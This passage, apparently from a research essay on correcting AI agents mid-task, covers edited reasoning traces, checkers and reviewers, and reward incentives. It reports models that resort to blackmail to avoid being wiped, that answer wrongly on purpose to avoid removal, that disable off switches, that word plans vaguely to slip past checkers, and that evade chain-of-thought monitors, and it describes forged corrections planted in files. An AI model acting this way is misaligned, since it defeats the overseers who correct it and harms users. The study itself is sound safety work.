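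Users can send a message to an agent that is already working. *KISS Sorcar* (2026), a coding assistant, delivers such messages to any running agent, and its developers describe a similar feature in Claude Code. For a developer who relies on a closed model, the results on new user messages and whole tasks are therefore more relevant than those on edited traces.

Most of the updates in these experiments are also new facts or changed requests. A model has no reason to resist an update like "The sides are 8" unless it is confused about which version is right. A policy correction, however, can conflict with what the user asked for. If the disk-space agent learns that the projects have a backup, it can revise its plan and free more space, but if a checker tells it to leave the projects alone, it has to accept a worse result by the measure it was given. An agent might handle the first message perfectly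 and still try to avoid complying with the second.

### Training models to withstand interruption

Wu and colleagues propose training models on simulated interruptions, rewarding correct answers and penalizing leakage, panic and self-doubt. Existing methods cover parts of this proposal.

The most developed part is training for sudden stops. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) draws a random limit on reasoning length during reinforcement learning, cuts the trace there, and rewards the model if a usable answer can be extracted. If p(b) is the probability of drawing limit b and R(b) the reward for the answer at that limit, training maximises

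Σ p(b) · R(b).

Suppose one model answers correctly 30% of the time when its reasoning is cut off halfway and 80% of the time with a full trace, while another scores 60% and 78%. Ordinary training rewards the first model more because it counts only answers from full traces. Training with random limits on reasoning length, with these two limits equally likely, rewards the second more because it averages 69% against 55%. *Avoiding Overthinking and Underthinking* (2026) builds on this method but criticises its fixed distribution of limits and its use of a separately trained component to write the answer. Neither objective teaches a model what to do with new information. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which studies models that keep reasoning when told not to, still lists training models to judge well when to stop as future work.

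An agent's earlier training may also affect how it responds to correction. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), tool-using models trained by reinforcement learning followed explicit guidance to switch tools, while models trained to imitate examples tended to continue as before and sometimes invented results. Both kinds did badly when the only signal was an empty result, which is another reason for a corrective prompt to name the problem.

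Some researchers train models directly on interruptions, though outside text-based reasoning. *What Did I Just Say?* (2026) trains a speech model on eight kinds of interruption, including corrections, disagreement and requests to stop. It also includes examples where the model should keep talking because the listener is only making a sound of acknowledgement. *DeRail* (2026) studies robots that drift back to their old task after the user changes the instruction. Its method compares the actions the robot would take for the new and old tasks, and steers it away from the old one. Robots trained on successful runs corrected this way performed better than those trained on the same number of ordinary successes, and the improvement carried over to later changes of instruction that they hadn't practised.

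A developer who can't retrain the agent can train the model that corrects it. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to a supervisor while the agent's weights stay fixed. Before this training, the same supervisor model already helped more by intervening during the run than by planning beforehand or reviewing afterward, and the number of steps the agent took hardly changed. Training then improved the intervening supervisor more than the planning or reviewing supervisors.

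Wu and colleagues propose penalizing self-doubt, but if every update in training is genuine, a model can avoid the penalty by accepting whatever appears in its trace, including a false claim that the user has approved a deletion. The training would also have to include false updates and reward the model for questioning them.

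## Whether an altered thought changes what the agent does

Correcting an agent by rewriting its thought, as Thought-Aligner does, relies on three assumptions: that the written thought causes the action, that the agent adopts the altered thought, and that it doesn't react to the alteration itself. For the disk-space agent, replacing "old project folders can go" has to change the command. The agent also mustn't return to the deletion a few lines later or decide that someone has tampered with its reasoning.

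Small experiments support fairly well the assumption that altering an agent's reasoning changes what it does. Whether the change lasts seems to depend on how much the model reasons afterward. There is the least evidence on how agents react to having their reasoning altered, especially when the correction conflicts with their task.

### Does the written thought cause the action?

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a reasoning trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. To test this, researchers change a step that should affect the answer and see whether the answer changes accordingly. If the answer stays the same, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached it.

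*Project Ariadne* (2026) applies this test to agents. If q is the task and s₁ … sₙ are the thoughts, the researcher replaces thought sₖ with a contradictory one, s′ₖ, and runs the agent again from there:

a\* = f(q, s₁, …, s′ₖ, s\*ₖ₊₁, …, s\*ₙ).

Here a\* is the new answer. The agent writes the starred thoughts afresh, so they can carry the change forward or undo it.

As with disruption, a single pair of runs proves little, so a better measure is the difference in how often the agent takes action a:

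effect = P(a | altered thought) − P(a | original thought).

If the disk-space agent deletes the projects in 80 of 100 continuations from its original thought and 10 of 100 from the altered one, the alteration lowers the deletion rate by 70 percentage points. Repeating the test with a harmless edit shows how much of that drop any edit would have caused.

Correction doesn't require full faithfulness, because the disk-space agent could leave out half its reasons for the deletion and still follow a rewritten thought.

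In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues ran this kind of test by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and replacing the text with filler. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises the results as showing that the traces might not be faithful, especially those of larger models.

More recent results depend heavily on the task. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces traces with three dots, or inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer, and finds that on its tasks models often settle on an answer before reasoning. *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter* (2026) overwrites the model's internal activations for the trace with those from a run without reasoning. In its pilot experiments, answers often depended only weakly on the trace, particularly in question answering. In some arithmetic and logic problems, though,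 stretches of the reasoning did affect the answer.

A model depends more on its reasoning trace when it can't solve the problem without writing out its reasoning. In a replication covering 11 models from six families, Dhoot found that models often followed a simple hint without acknowledging it. When using the hint required computation, they did this at a rate barely above the baseline.

### Two experiments with agents

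Many of an agent's decisions resemble the harder problems, because the right action depends on what has happened so far. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) built a small file system in which an agent has to archive log files without touching any that are locked. From time to time, a background job locks or unlocks a file and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked, so the agent has to work this out from the history.

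Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file when it answered directly, and in 1.4% to 2.3% when it reasoned first. To test whether the content of the reasoning caused this difference, Mouseli and Moayedi made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. They gave the agent the reasoning it had written for the other history in the pair.

With its own reasoning, Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs. With the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs, almost as many as the 45 in which it moved the file when it was unlocked. The same change took a second model, Qwen3.5-9B, from moving the locked file in none of 104 pairs to moving it in 41. Both models followed the supplied reasoning even though it contradicted the history they were given.

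The results were less uniform when the lock had changed since the start. Qwen3-8B still followed the swapped reasoning, moving the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs, compared with 4 without the swap. The swap made little difference for Qwen3.5-9B, which moved the file in 12 of 303 pairs, compared with 7 without it.

When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences in the trace stating whether the file was locked, the agent changed its action in just one pair. The action seems to depend more on the conclusion and plan in the trace than on the facts leading up to them. Correcting the disk-space agent's belief about backups would probably achieve little if the next sentence were still "so I'll delete the folders".

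Supplying the facts without reasoning didn't work well either. On a fixed set of histories, Qwen3-8B violated the rule in 49% of attempts when it didn't reason. Adding an accurate table of the locks just before the command reduced this to 32%, while letting the model reason reduced it to 6%. A correction should therefore either contain the new plan or leave the agent time to work one out.

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid where it had to collect a key and open a door to reach its goal. They interrupted its reasoning at various points, added one sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct, and forced it to choose a move immediately.

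| Probability of the eventual move before the insertion | Cases where the inserted move became the first choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 100% |
| 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or higher | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence changed the model's first choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the effect came mostly from the inserted sentence's content. The model became harder to redirect as its confidence rose. Its first choice changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the trace.

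After that point, much of the reasoning may have no effect on the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) changes numbers in the text a model writes after its answer has formed, and concludes that this text has little or no influence, even where the model appears to recheck its work. This finding is compatible with Okcu and colleagues' 62.5%, because a changed number is much easier to ignore than a sentence asserting a different decision. It also means a late "wait, let me check" is poor evidence that the agent is reconsidering a deletion.

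Both agent experiments used small models in toy environments. They also made the model act immediately after the altered text, so it had no chance to revise its reasoning first.

### Does the change last?

A model can respond to an altered step in several ways as it continues reasoning. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a shopper with 5 apples buys 3 more, and the researchers change the step to say that she buys 7 and has 12. The model may ignore the change and continue with 8, notice that the problem says 3 and correct the step, or carry the 12 forward. The first two responses give the right answer here, but when a checker fixes a mistaken step, the correction works only if the model carries it forward.

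Models can usually recover from changes to their reasoning on problems they can solve. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* tested nine open-weight models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all nine had answered correctly. It altered their reasoning traces at five points and sampled eight continuations each time. The seven kinds of edit included a paraphrase, random characters, a faulty step and an invented mathematical fact. In most settings, the majority of continuations still reached the right answer for nearly every problem. Early edits did more damage, and larger models generally recovered better.

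This is good for a mathematics tutor but worrying for a checker, because a model that repairs inserted mistakes could also undo inserted corrections. The comparison is limited, since a model can recompute a sum from the problem statement but may find nothing on the laptop that shows whether the user still needs the project folders.

Recovering from noise and misleading edits sometimes lengthened the traces by more than 200%. Paraphrasing shortened them but lowered accuracy, because it suppressed expressions of doubt such as "wait" that help models correct themselves. A checker that rewrites a hesitant thought as polished prose might therefore remove a doubt that would have saved the folders.

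Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, studied decisions instead of arithmetic. In their main scenario, a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair. The researchers tried to prevent this by inserting sentences into its reasoning that expressed, for example, doubt, ethical concerns or another option.

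They compared two sources for these sentences. "Off-policy" text is text the model would not plausibly have written at that point, such as a handwritten sentence or one from another model's trace. "Policy" here means the model's own way of generating text, not the rules a checker enforces. For "on-policy" text, they had the model write many possible next sentences and chose one with the intended meaning.

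Off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. On-policy sentences had much larger effects, including a 100% reduction for some targets. Results were similar in a whistleblowing scenario.

In the blackmail cases, handwritten sentences initially changed the plan almost as often as on-policy sentences did (64.7% versus 67.4% within 128 characters of the insertion). But they hardly changed the outcome, presumably because the models later returned to blackmail. Macar and colleagues report that models often ignored or quickly overwrote text that didn't fit the surrounding reasoning. A developer who checked only the sentence after a correction would overestimate how well the correction works.

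Deleting a bad thought can fail in the same way, because the model may write it again. Macar and colleagues removed a sentence, let the model continue, and intervened again each time the same idea came back. They call the number of interventions needed the sentence's resilience. To measure its effect, they compared the outcomes p when the idea was gone from the whole trace with the outcomes q when the sentence was present:

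D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(outcome) · log [p(outcome) / q(outcome)].

The measured effect of removing an idea is zero if the removal changes nothing. For statements about the model's own survival, it was only about 0.001 to 0.003, and one to four interventions were enough to remove them. Sentences that planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. A checker that deleted "my survival takes precedence" would remove the most alarming sentence in the trace but barely change what the agent does. "Old project folders can go" is a planning sentence, so it is worth correcting, but the idea may well come back.

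Sometimes an action results from many thoughts rather than one. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, then moved growing portions of the resulting traces into a prompt without the hint. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they moved more of the trace, and the increase was usually gradual. If the disk-space agent had concluded from a misleading note that the projects were obsolete, the note's influence could be spread over many harmless-looking sentences. The harness might then have to restart the reasoning from before the agent read the note.

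### A disagreement about how to edit

A later experiment reached nearly the opposite conclusion about inserted text. It compared three ways of steering reasoning models, including DeepSeek R1, by editing their traces during generation:

- replacing phrases such as "I should refuse" with prepared text that says the opposite;
- inserting the same prepared text at random, about once every tenth of the trace;
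- deleting an unwanted phrase and having the model rewrite the passage until the phrase disappeared, with up to ten attempts.

The researchers tested these methods on five behaviours: blackmail, exploiting flaws in a scoring system, noticing that a task is a test, complying with harmful requests, and complying when told that refusal would lead to retraining. Random insertion worked best on most of them, while replacing phrases was competitive only for scoring exploits. Rewriting did not help with any of them, no matter how many edits the researchers allowed. The edits also improved on what a carefully optimised prompt achieved alone. The researchers recommend random insertion as a simple first method.

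Without additional prompting, none of the methods made R1 comply with harmful requests, because it refused almost immediately and left little reasoning to edit. With additional prompting, it could be made to comply. In one run, R1 was asked for advice on insurance fraud. It went back to refusing after the first replacement but gave the advice after the second. Someone who can edit a trace to make an agent safer can apparently also edit it to make the agent less safe.

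The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments used resampling differently. Macar and colleagues selected sentences that expressed the meaning they wanted. The later experiment only rejected sentences containing unwanted phrases, so a model that couldn't write "leverage" could still plan blackmail in other words. Ten reminders are also harder to overwrite than one, so repetition may explain the remaining difference.

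A checker therefore probably needs to state what the agent should do instead, and may need to repeat it. Selecting from the model's own sentences seems to work best when there is time, but Macar and colleagues consider that their version takes too much computation to monitor an agent live. An agent that writes one short thought and then acts is easier to correct because it has less chance to return to the old plan before its next command. Over a long run, the old plan can still come back in a later thought, much as AgentTether's guidance lost its influence after about a dozen tool calls.

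### When the correction is wrong

Mouseli and Moayedi's swap also shows that a mistaken correction can cause harm. The agent had the right history and would have left the locked file alone without the swap. Similarly, a checker that wrongly writes that the projects have a backup could cause the deletion it was supposed to prevent.

The danger seems even greater in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026). Ou asked six models to write a haiku about one topic, such as a cellphone, while altering their internal activations to resemble those of a model preparing to write about another, such as a quark. When Ou had the models quote the request, the models gave the wrong topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Four of the models finished enough poems to score, and 95 of their 96 poems were about the injected topic.

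Warnings hardly helped. Even when the prompt named the real topic, only 3% of the poems were about that topic alone. One model, R1-Qwen-7B, often explained the contradiction with an invented story, such as the user making a mistake and then correcting it. Such stories appeared in 46% of the traces Ou examined after the explicit warning.

However, this is weak evidence about written corrections, because Ou changed activations, not text. In a control with R1-Qwen-7B, Ou instead wrote the wrong topic into the user's request. The explicit warning then brought the model back to the right topic in 6 of 8 cases, but vaguer warnings did not. Eight cases with one model are too few to establish a rate, and the mistake was in the request rather than the model's reasoning. Still, the control suggests that a written mistake is much easier to repair than an altered activation, as long as someone notices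 it and says specifically what is wrong.

### Does the model notice the edit?

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, tested the open models GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking. They altered half of the reasoning traces, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The six edits were inserting an irrelevant step, deleting a step, deleting the second half of the trace, paraphrasing a step, paraphrasing the whole trace, and replacing the trace with another model's.

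In early tests without a warning that someone might have edited the trace, the models did no better than chance at detecting edits. With a warning, they generally did slightly better than chance, but often the difference was not statistically significant. On two of the three question sets, the models usually missed even the deletion of half the trace. They were about as good at spotting changes in another model's trace as in their own, so they seem to notice odd reasoning in general without recognising their own style.

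Napa and colleagues then told the models the type of edit and asked them to locate it. On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the models located an irrelevant inserted step in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases, but a deleted or paraphrased step in only a few percent. The inserted step seems to have been easy to find because it was irrelevant. In a related detection test, accuracy fell well below chance when the inserted step was on topic but didn't follow from the one before.

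A safety correction should be hard to spot because it is on topic, but it also changes the agent's decision, while most of these edits didn't change the answer. Earlier informal experiments, which Napa and colleagues extend, found that models are more likely to notice edits that affect their decisions or contradict their instructions. In one run, DeepSeek R1 had instructions to act harmfully and to call out any tampering. It identified an inserted thought about giving ethical medical advice as tampering, rejected it, and returned to its harmful plan.

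Another of those experiments told R1 to answer questions incorrectly to avoid being removed. R1 still did so when its reasoning began with a statement that it was honest and must choose the correct answer. This experiment is closer to the disk-space case than deleting a step from a mathematics solution is, because the correction again opposes what the agent has been told to achieve.

Napa and colleagues couldn't test the strongest closed models, which they suspect would be the best at detecting edits. It therefore isn't safe to assume from the open models' poor results that a current frontier agent won't notice an edit.

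### Labelled and unmarked changes

Wu and colleagues found that models often treat a labelled update as doubtful and continue with the old problem. In the swap and insertion experiments, models usually followed unmarked text. One explanation is that a label leads the model to compare two versions and check whether the new one is genuine, while an unmarked edit leaves only one version in the reasoning.

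The label may not be the only cause. Wu and colleagues' updates contradicted a problem statement that was still in the context, and the models had to continue reasoning, whereas the models in the agent experiments had to act at once. When Wu and colleagues kept the update the same but added a sentence in the model's own voice accepting it, the doubt disappeared on easier mathematics problems. That sentence openly mentioned the update, so the result shows that wording a correction as the model's own thought can help, but gives no reason to hide where the correction came from.

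### The case for and against telling the agent

Silent correction gives the agent no message to argue with or doubt, and it puts the corrected thought directly before the action, where altered text had a strong effect in the experiments. Warning an agent about edits can also cause false alarms. In the experiment where R1 had to answer incorrectly, it reported tampering in 20% of runs before anyone had edited its trace.

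But silent correction works best when the model doesn't notice it, and future models may be better at noticing than the open ones Napa and colleagues tested. A model that notices an inserted sentence in its reasoning may discard it, even if the sentence is right. A silent edit also makes the checker's mistakes harder to catch. Suppose the checker has overlooked a message in which the user told the agent she no longer needs the old projects. If the checker objects openly, the agent can point to that message, but it has less reason to question "these folders may hold work the user needs" when the sentence appears among its own thoughts.

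A developer who prefers open correction could tell the agent in advance that a checker may edit its thoughts. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) observes that without such an instruction, a model may treat an edit that conflicts with the original input as an inconsistency in the prompt. It tests increasingly strong instructions, up to one that makes the edited material the most authoritative evidence, even against common sense. That would be a bad rule for an agent with access to someone's files, because the agent would also defer to a mistaken checker or to an attacker who could write into its thoughts.

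Whatever the agent is told, the harness should log the original thought, the replacement and the reason for the change where the user can read them. Otherwise, someone investigating a later failure would mistake the checker's words for the agent's and might conclude that the agent had planned to protect the folders.

Open correction seems the better default for most agents, because a wrong correction is easier to fix if the agent can question it. The checker can still put the correction where a silent edit would go. For example, it could replace the disk-space agent's thought with "The checker stopped the deletion because these folders may hold the only copy. I'll clear the cache and ask about the rest." This wording is true, gives the reason, and states the new plan just before the agent acts. None of these experiments compared such a correction with a silent one on the same agent, so the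 choice is still a matter of judgement.

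## Whether correction can be gamed

An open correction gives the disk-space agent the reason for the change of plan. The agent can use that reason to work out which other folders to leave alone, or what the checker looks for. An agent that knows what the checker looks for can game it, which means satisfying the checker while defeating the purpose of the policy.

To protect the user's work, the policy in the example allows the agent to delete only what the computer can download or rebuild. Suppose the agent calls the project folders "cached data" because thoughts worded that way pass the check, and then deletes them. This counts as gaming even if the agent doesn't intend to deceive anyone, since training can produce the habit without a plan. It is closely related to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the developer wanted the score to measure.

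An honest error can do the same damage. The agent might mistake the folders for a cache because one of them is named "cache_old", and it would have done so even without a checker. Competent rerouting looks more like gaming, because the agent changes its plan in response to the checker. For example, after the checker refuses a deletion, the agent might compress the folders instead, which gets past the checker without losing any of the user's work.

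A developer can tell honest errors from responses to the checker by changing the checker and leaving the policy alone. Suppose an agent mislabels project folders in 5% of runs when no checker reads its reasoning and in 30% when one does. The 5% is probably honest error, and the increase is a response to the checker. If the developer then lets the checker look inside the folders, the checker will still approve the plan to compress them but will reject the plan to delete mislabelled ones.

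### Adapting within one run

An agent with fixed weights can still adapt to a refusal once it is in the context. The persistence that OpenAI warns about in long-running models also gives the checker more opportunities to be wrong. If a checker misses 5% of forbidden actions and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

With only three attempts, the chance is about 14%. The checker's errors are more likely to be independent if the attempts differ, since it will probably give the same verdict on the same command twice.

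An agent can get a bad plan past a checker without trying to game it. If the checker refuses one plan for freeing space, an agent that honestly keeps looking for another will stop at the first one the checker approves, which may be one it has misjudged. Each new plan gives the checker another chance to make that mistake. A harness can limit this by counting refusals over the whole run and handing the task to the user after a few.

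Corrections should also explain the policy's purpose and reveal as little as possible about how the checker recognises violations. Those details can go in the log. For example, "These folders may hold the only copy of the user's work" gives the agent a reason that applies to any folder. A message such as "This command matched the rule against deleting outside the cache" mostly describes the rule, which helps the agent find something the rule doesn't cover.

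### Learning from changed actions

The incentive to game a checker can become much stronger when a developer trains the agent on corrected runs. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analysed how standard reinforcement learning algorithms respond when something changes the agent's actions. They start from a Markov decision process, the usual model of a reinforcement learning task. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, a reward for each action in each state, and the discount factor γ. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one function,

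P_A(a | π, s),

which is the probability that action a actually happens in state s when the agent's learned policy is π. Without a checker, this is just π(a | s), the probability that the agent chooses a.

This framework covers the interruptions in the theory of safe interruptibility and many other cases, because P_A can depend on the whole learned policy. It can describe a supervisor who inspects a neural network's internal activity and lets the agent proceed only if satisfied, or a checker that reads the agent's thoughts.

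An agent might avoid such modifications by steering towards situations where they constrain it less, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. Langlois and Everitt call the incentive to do this an adversarial state incentive. An agent might also change its behaviour to avoid triggering the modification, for example by falsely appearing interpretable to an overseer. They call the incentive to do this an adversarial policy incentive, and an agent that mislabelled the project folders would be acting on it.

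Suppose the disk-space agent makes a single choice between deleting the projects, for a reward of 40, and clearing the cache, for a reward of 12. The checker stops 90% of attempted deletions, and a stopped run earns 0. Then

P_A(delete | π) = 0.1 · π(delete)

P_A(stop | π) = 0.9 · π(delete)

P_A(clear | π) = π(clear).

An algorithm that directly maximises reward compares the average reward from each attempt. Attempting the deletion earns 0.1 × 40 = 4 on average, so the agent learns to clear the cache. Q-learning instead credits each reward to the action the harness carried out. The few deletions it carries out each earn 40, so the estimated value of deletion is 40 and the agent keeps attempting it.

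The reward maximiser behaves better here, but only because the checker is good. If the checker catches a share c of the deletions, attempting one earns 40 × (1 − c) on average, which exceeds 12 once c falls below 70%. If it catches only 50% of the deletions that the agent plans in vague terms, attempting one of those earns 20 on average, so maximising reward favours vague plans to delete. Q-learning gives deletion a value of 40 however often the checker catches it, so it creates no pressure towards vagueness.

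The result also depends on what the checker does when it catches an attempted deletion. If it catches 90% of attempts and clears the cache instead of stopping the run, attempting the deletion earns an average of 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 12 = 14.8, compared with 12 for planning to clear the cache from the start. A correction that lets the run succeed can therefore make a bad plan worth trying, even if the checker usually catches it.

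### Which algorithms ignore the checker

Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning ignores every kind of modification, not just interruptions. Its target always uses the best next action and doesn't depend on P_A, so it converges to the same values with or without a checker.

Whether Sarsa takes account of modifications depends on the version. Virtual Sarsa works like Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa and also ignores them. Empirical Sarsa, which learns from the action that actually happened next, takes account of modifications at later steps but not at the current one. This gives it an incentive to avoid supervised situations but not to disguise its current action. Evolution strategies, which try many variants of a learned policy and favour those that score best, maximise reward directly and have both incentives.

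The researchers tested these algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite of its choice. In simulation, completing the task properly earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. When the agent enters the real task, a supervisor simulates its learned policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3.

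The average rewards below are calculated from these rules, without discounting. The last row is the honest policy, for comparison.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit; supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
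| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

Each algorithm reached the same result in all 100 of its training runs. Evolution strategies found the policy that gets the most reward, which behaves well in simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their blocked attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. A developer can likewise learn that the reward is wrong from a steady stream of blocked deletions in a checker's log. If the number of blocked deletions falls, the agent could have stopped planning them, or the checker could have stopped catching them.

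An agent that ignores modifications to its actions can also fail to avoid harmful ones. In another test, the agent can earn a small reward by drinking whisky on the way to its goal, but many of its moves then become random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. A developer can sometimes get an agent to leave the switch alone and avoid the whisky by choosing what to record. If the record contains the move the agent intended, the random moves look like part of the environment, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky.

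These results don't transfer directly to language models. The convergence proofs need conditions much like those in Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, and the experiments didn't include policy-gradient methods. Those methods reinforce whatever scored well, so the incentives they create are probably closest to those created by evolution strategies.

The formal model also assumes that the agent doesn't observe the modification when it decides. *Discovering Agents* (2022) restates the model as a causal diagram in which the decision can depend on the state but not on the result of the override. A language-model agent, however, reads a refusal before its next step, so the override becomes part of the next state. Even an agent whose training ignored the checker can then respond to the override.

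### Pressure on the reasoning trace

Baker and colleagues (2025) found that penalising bad thoughts in training can teach a model to hide them while it continues to misbehave. One precaution is to assign rewards without using the reasoning trace.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines recommend hiding the agent's reasoning from automated graders, the models that score training runs. Graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, so they have to recognise these attempts from other evidence, such as the agent's actions.

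A developer can break this rule by accident. OpenAI found that graders had scored reasoning traces in some of the training of its recent models. It presented evidence that this had not damaged its ability to monitor them. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined that evidence in Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought.)

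If a checker reads the agent's thoughts during training, hiding the trace from the grader doesn't remove the pressure on the agent's wording, since the checker still affects the outcome being graded. In the two-action example, even if the grader measured only gigabytes freed, vague plans to delete would still earn 20 on average and plain ones 4, because the checker's verdict determines which runs finish.

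A developer could remove this pressure by leaving the checker out of training and using an isolated environment where a deletion harms nobody. But the agent would then learn to delete the projects for the full reward of 40, so the reward needs fixing too. If the grader subtracts 100 whenever a run destroys the user's work, a completed deletion earns −60. With the checker in place, a plain plan to delete then averages −6 and a vague one −30, so getting past the checker makes the agent's result worse. Clearing the cache still earns 12. This works only if the grader can detect the loss, which is much easier in a simulation where the developer knows which folders matter than on a real laptop.

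### Less revealing traces

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that require little reasoning.

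Most of these findings come from tests in which Astra was told to evade its monitors, so they are better evidence of what it can do than of what it tends to do. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. This is encouraging, but if the flags came from monitors that read the trace, some of the drop could be due to a less revealing trace rather than better behaviour.

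The cause of the lower monitorability is also uncertain. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that researchers worry it may be easily weakened by changes in training, data sources and scale. Architecture may also contribute. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more computation that never appears in the trace.

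The safety experts in Fortune's report feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Their concern was not that the design necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Astra's lower monitorability is therefore weak evidence that training taught it to hide bad thoughts. It is still a problem for any checker that reads thoughts, because the checker can't correct a plan that the trace leaves out. It would have to judge the command and its likely effects instead.

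### Keeping the reviewer out of training

In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), alignment researcher Herd proposes having separate copies of a language model review an agent's plans before it acts. A fresh copy would receive the plan and scripted questions, such as how the plan might fail and what its worst side effect could be. Other copies would estimate how likely those outcomes are, and ordinary code would average the estimates. If the likely harm exceeded a threshold, the system would have the agent revise the plan or ask a person.

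The reviewer is independent in that it hasn't read the long reasoning behind the plan. An agent's reasoning may have led it to believe that the project folders are worthless, but a fresh copy that has to name the worst side effect of deleting them will probably mention lost work. Herd argues that an agent planning deliberate harm would have to outsmart a system of other copies. He also expects the review to add little overhead, because developers will want a similar check to catch plans that won't work.

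This kind of review can help even when the agent's trace is incomplete, because the reviewer can judge the consequences of the plan itself. It is less useful against blind spots that all copies of a model share. Herd doesn't consider it reliable enough for an agent to run unsupervised, and recommends combining it with other safeguards, including outside review.

A commenter on Herd's post asked whether the reviewer would supply a danger score for training. If it did, continued training would teach the agent to satisfy the reviewer, much as the reward maximiser learns to get past its checker. Herd replied that the reviewer only vetoes decisions. The agents he had in mind didn't update their weights, and he expected later ones to learn by writing text files about their experiences. He hoped developers wouldn't add reinforcement learning during use, because it would bring back the problems of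 optimising a goal that nobody had carefully defined.

The commenter shared this hope but was pessimistic, because continuous training is such an obvious way to make agents more capable. His alternative was to finish training, freeze the weights, and use the reviewer only after deployment, so that its decisions never affect the weights. This seems good where it is practical, and it follows the same logic as hiding the trace from graders. But it works only as long as the developer keeps the reviewed runs out of the next model's training data.

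Even with frozen weights, an agent that keeps notes can learn about its reviewer. A note such as "plans that mention deletion get rejected" could influence every later run. The developers can also make the reviewer more lenient without training anything. Herd acknowledges that they will want to avoid a reviewer that uses too many resources or vetoes too many plans. If they keep rewriting its questions until vetoes become rare, they may end up with a reviewer that approves nearly everything. Testing each new version on a fixed set of harmful plans would help them notice this.

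### Corrections from someone else

An agent may also read text that only looks like a correction. Someone who wants files deleted might write "The checker has approved this deletion" in a file or web page. If the agent readily accepts corrections, anyone who can write where they appear can manipulate it, but if it doubts them all, it is hard to correct, like the models that questioned Wu and colleagues' genuine updates. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice reduced this doubt, but it could also make a forged update more believable.

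Training a model to judge corrections better can't fully protect it from forged ones, because its output probabilities depend only on its context. If a genuine correction and a forged one put the same text in the same place, the context c is the same, so the model accepts both with the same probability, P(accept | c). An agent that accepts 95% of genuine corrections would also accept 95% of forgeries identical to them. Models are also often poor at detecting edits to their reasoning, which makes them a poor safeguard against someone who can make such edits.

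The harness has to authenticate the source of a correction outside the model. It can require credentials from anyone who sends one, then deliver verified messages through a channel that nothing else can write to. Text from files, web pages and tools stays out of that channel, even if it is labeled as a correction. The harness adds a marker to genuine corrections and removes that marker from all other text, so a forger can't reproduce it.

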